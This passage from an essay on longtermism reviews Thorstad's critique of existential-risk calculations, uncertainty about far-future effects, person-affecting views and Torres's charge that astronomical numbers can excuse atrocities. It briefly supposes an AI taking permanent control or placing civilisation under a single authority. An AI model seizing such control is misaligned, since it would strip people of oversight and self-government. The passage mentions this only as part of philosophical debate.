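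The same model reduces Greaves and MacAskill's result for AI safety. With ten billion lives per century and a total risk of 1 per cent, $100 saves one life instead of 100. With a total risk of 20 per cent, it saves 0.05, only twice as many as mosquito nets do. (That keeps the AI risk at 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks AI accounts for most of the 20 per cent would get a much higher figure.)

Expansion into space changes the calculation because later centuries would hold more people. Thorstad considers value that grows in proportion to time or to its square. If settlement spreads at a steady speed, value grows as the cube of time. By his method, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 600,000 times the value of the present century if r, the risk per century, is 1 per cent, but only 60 times if r is 20 per cent. The value of reducing risk is therefore astronomical only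 if the long-run risk is low.

Many longtermists expect existential risk to become low because they think we are living through a "time of perils" that will end once humanity has learned to manage its new technologies. Thorstad calculates that this makes reducing risk now more valuable if the dangerous period is short. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth as much as 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, since humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

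Thorstad finds the arguments for a sudden drop in risk weak. World unity, for example, would make each government care about everyone's safety instead of only its own citizens', but China and India each already have more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so the stakes for them would grow less than sevenfold. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that longtermists overlook how risk accumulates. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk must stay below two in a million per century.

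One reply, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Even modest doubt about Thorstad's pessimism makes humanity's expected future very long again. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and has a 1 per cent chance of then falling to one in a million per century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is about 10,000 centuries, nearly all of it from that 1 per cent chance. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether lasting safety is possible. He leaves aside the suggestion that AI might provide that safety, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the other dangers.

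### Ignorance of long-run effects

Nobody knows what today's actions will do over millions of years, and we may be as badly mistaken as longtermists in the Middle Ages would have been. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that such people might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would never have thought of promoting science.

Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill cite asteroid protection as a relatively solid example of how to help the far future. Thorstad points out that leading pessimists oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth.

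If an action helps with probability p and otherwise does equal harm, its expected benefit is multiplied by 2p − 1. Spending on AI safety, which saves 100 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, still matches mosquito nets if p is as low as 50.0125 per cent. But this requires a reason to believe that p is 50.0125 per cent and not 49.9, and evidence about the far future is rarely that precise. One objection in the discussion of *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a forum post that still uses the figure of 10⁵⁸, is that an action's expected value has to include the errors in estimating it, so the difficulty of estimating is a problem for longtermism itself.

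Greaves and MacAskill answer that random side effects cancel out, while work on AI safety is at least more likely to make AI safer than to make it more dangerous. They add that if today's projects are all too uncertain, society could pay for research or save the money until a better opportunity appears. That is a good reply to someone who expects to learn more, but it doesn't help if the effects will always be too complex to predict.

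### People who may never exist

The 2003 paper had already considered the view that possible people have no claim on us, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence starts from that view. Greaves and MacAskill add that the view mainly affects the argument about extinction. A large population would exist whether or not an AI or a dictator took permanent control, but the takeover would affect how well people lived. That difference can matter on most versions of the view, but not on the strictest, because different people would exist in each case and so nobody would be better or worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reject the strictest version because it would also remove most of the reason to prevent climate change, whose worst effects will fall on people not yet born.

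The calculation can also count only the eight billion people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, $100 of safety work then saves 0.008 lives, a third as many as $100 spent on mosquito nets. But they also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5 per cent. With that figure in place of 0.1 per cent, $100 of safety work saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as the nets, so on those assumptions the case for it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people.

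### Torres's charge

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once wrote in support of longtermism, argued in 2021 essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* that people can use the numbers to excuse terrible acts. Torres pointed to an early paper in which Bostrom had called history's worst disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The arithmetic supports this worry. If 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, an atrocity that kills a million people but lowers the risk of losing the future by one part in 10⁵⁰ saves, in expectation, a hundred times as many lives as it takes. No one could measure so small a change, so a fanatic could claim that almost any act would achieve it.

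Greaves and MacAskill reply that strong longtermism would not have justified the guillotine, even if the French Revolution had good effects in the long run. They hold that some acts are wrong, or very nearly always wrong, whatever good they do. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good, and that France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

Their first answer isn't available to a strict utilitarian, for whom an act is wrong only because of its results. It is also in tension with their argument elsewhere in the paper that moral rules should give more weight to consequences as the stakes rise. They apply this to small sacrifices, such as giving money or changing careers, and exempt serious wrongs. But they don't say how high the stakes must be to end the exemption, even though 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake. Their second answer relies on people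 looking for the harmless alternative, but someone convinced that the whole future depends on acting now may not look for it.

A milder form of Torres's charge doesn't involve violence. Money spent on AI safety can't be spent on mosquito nets, and real children die without them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their view would change many of society's current priorities, but they deny that the benefits of the nets are small.
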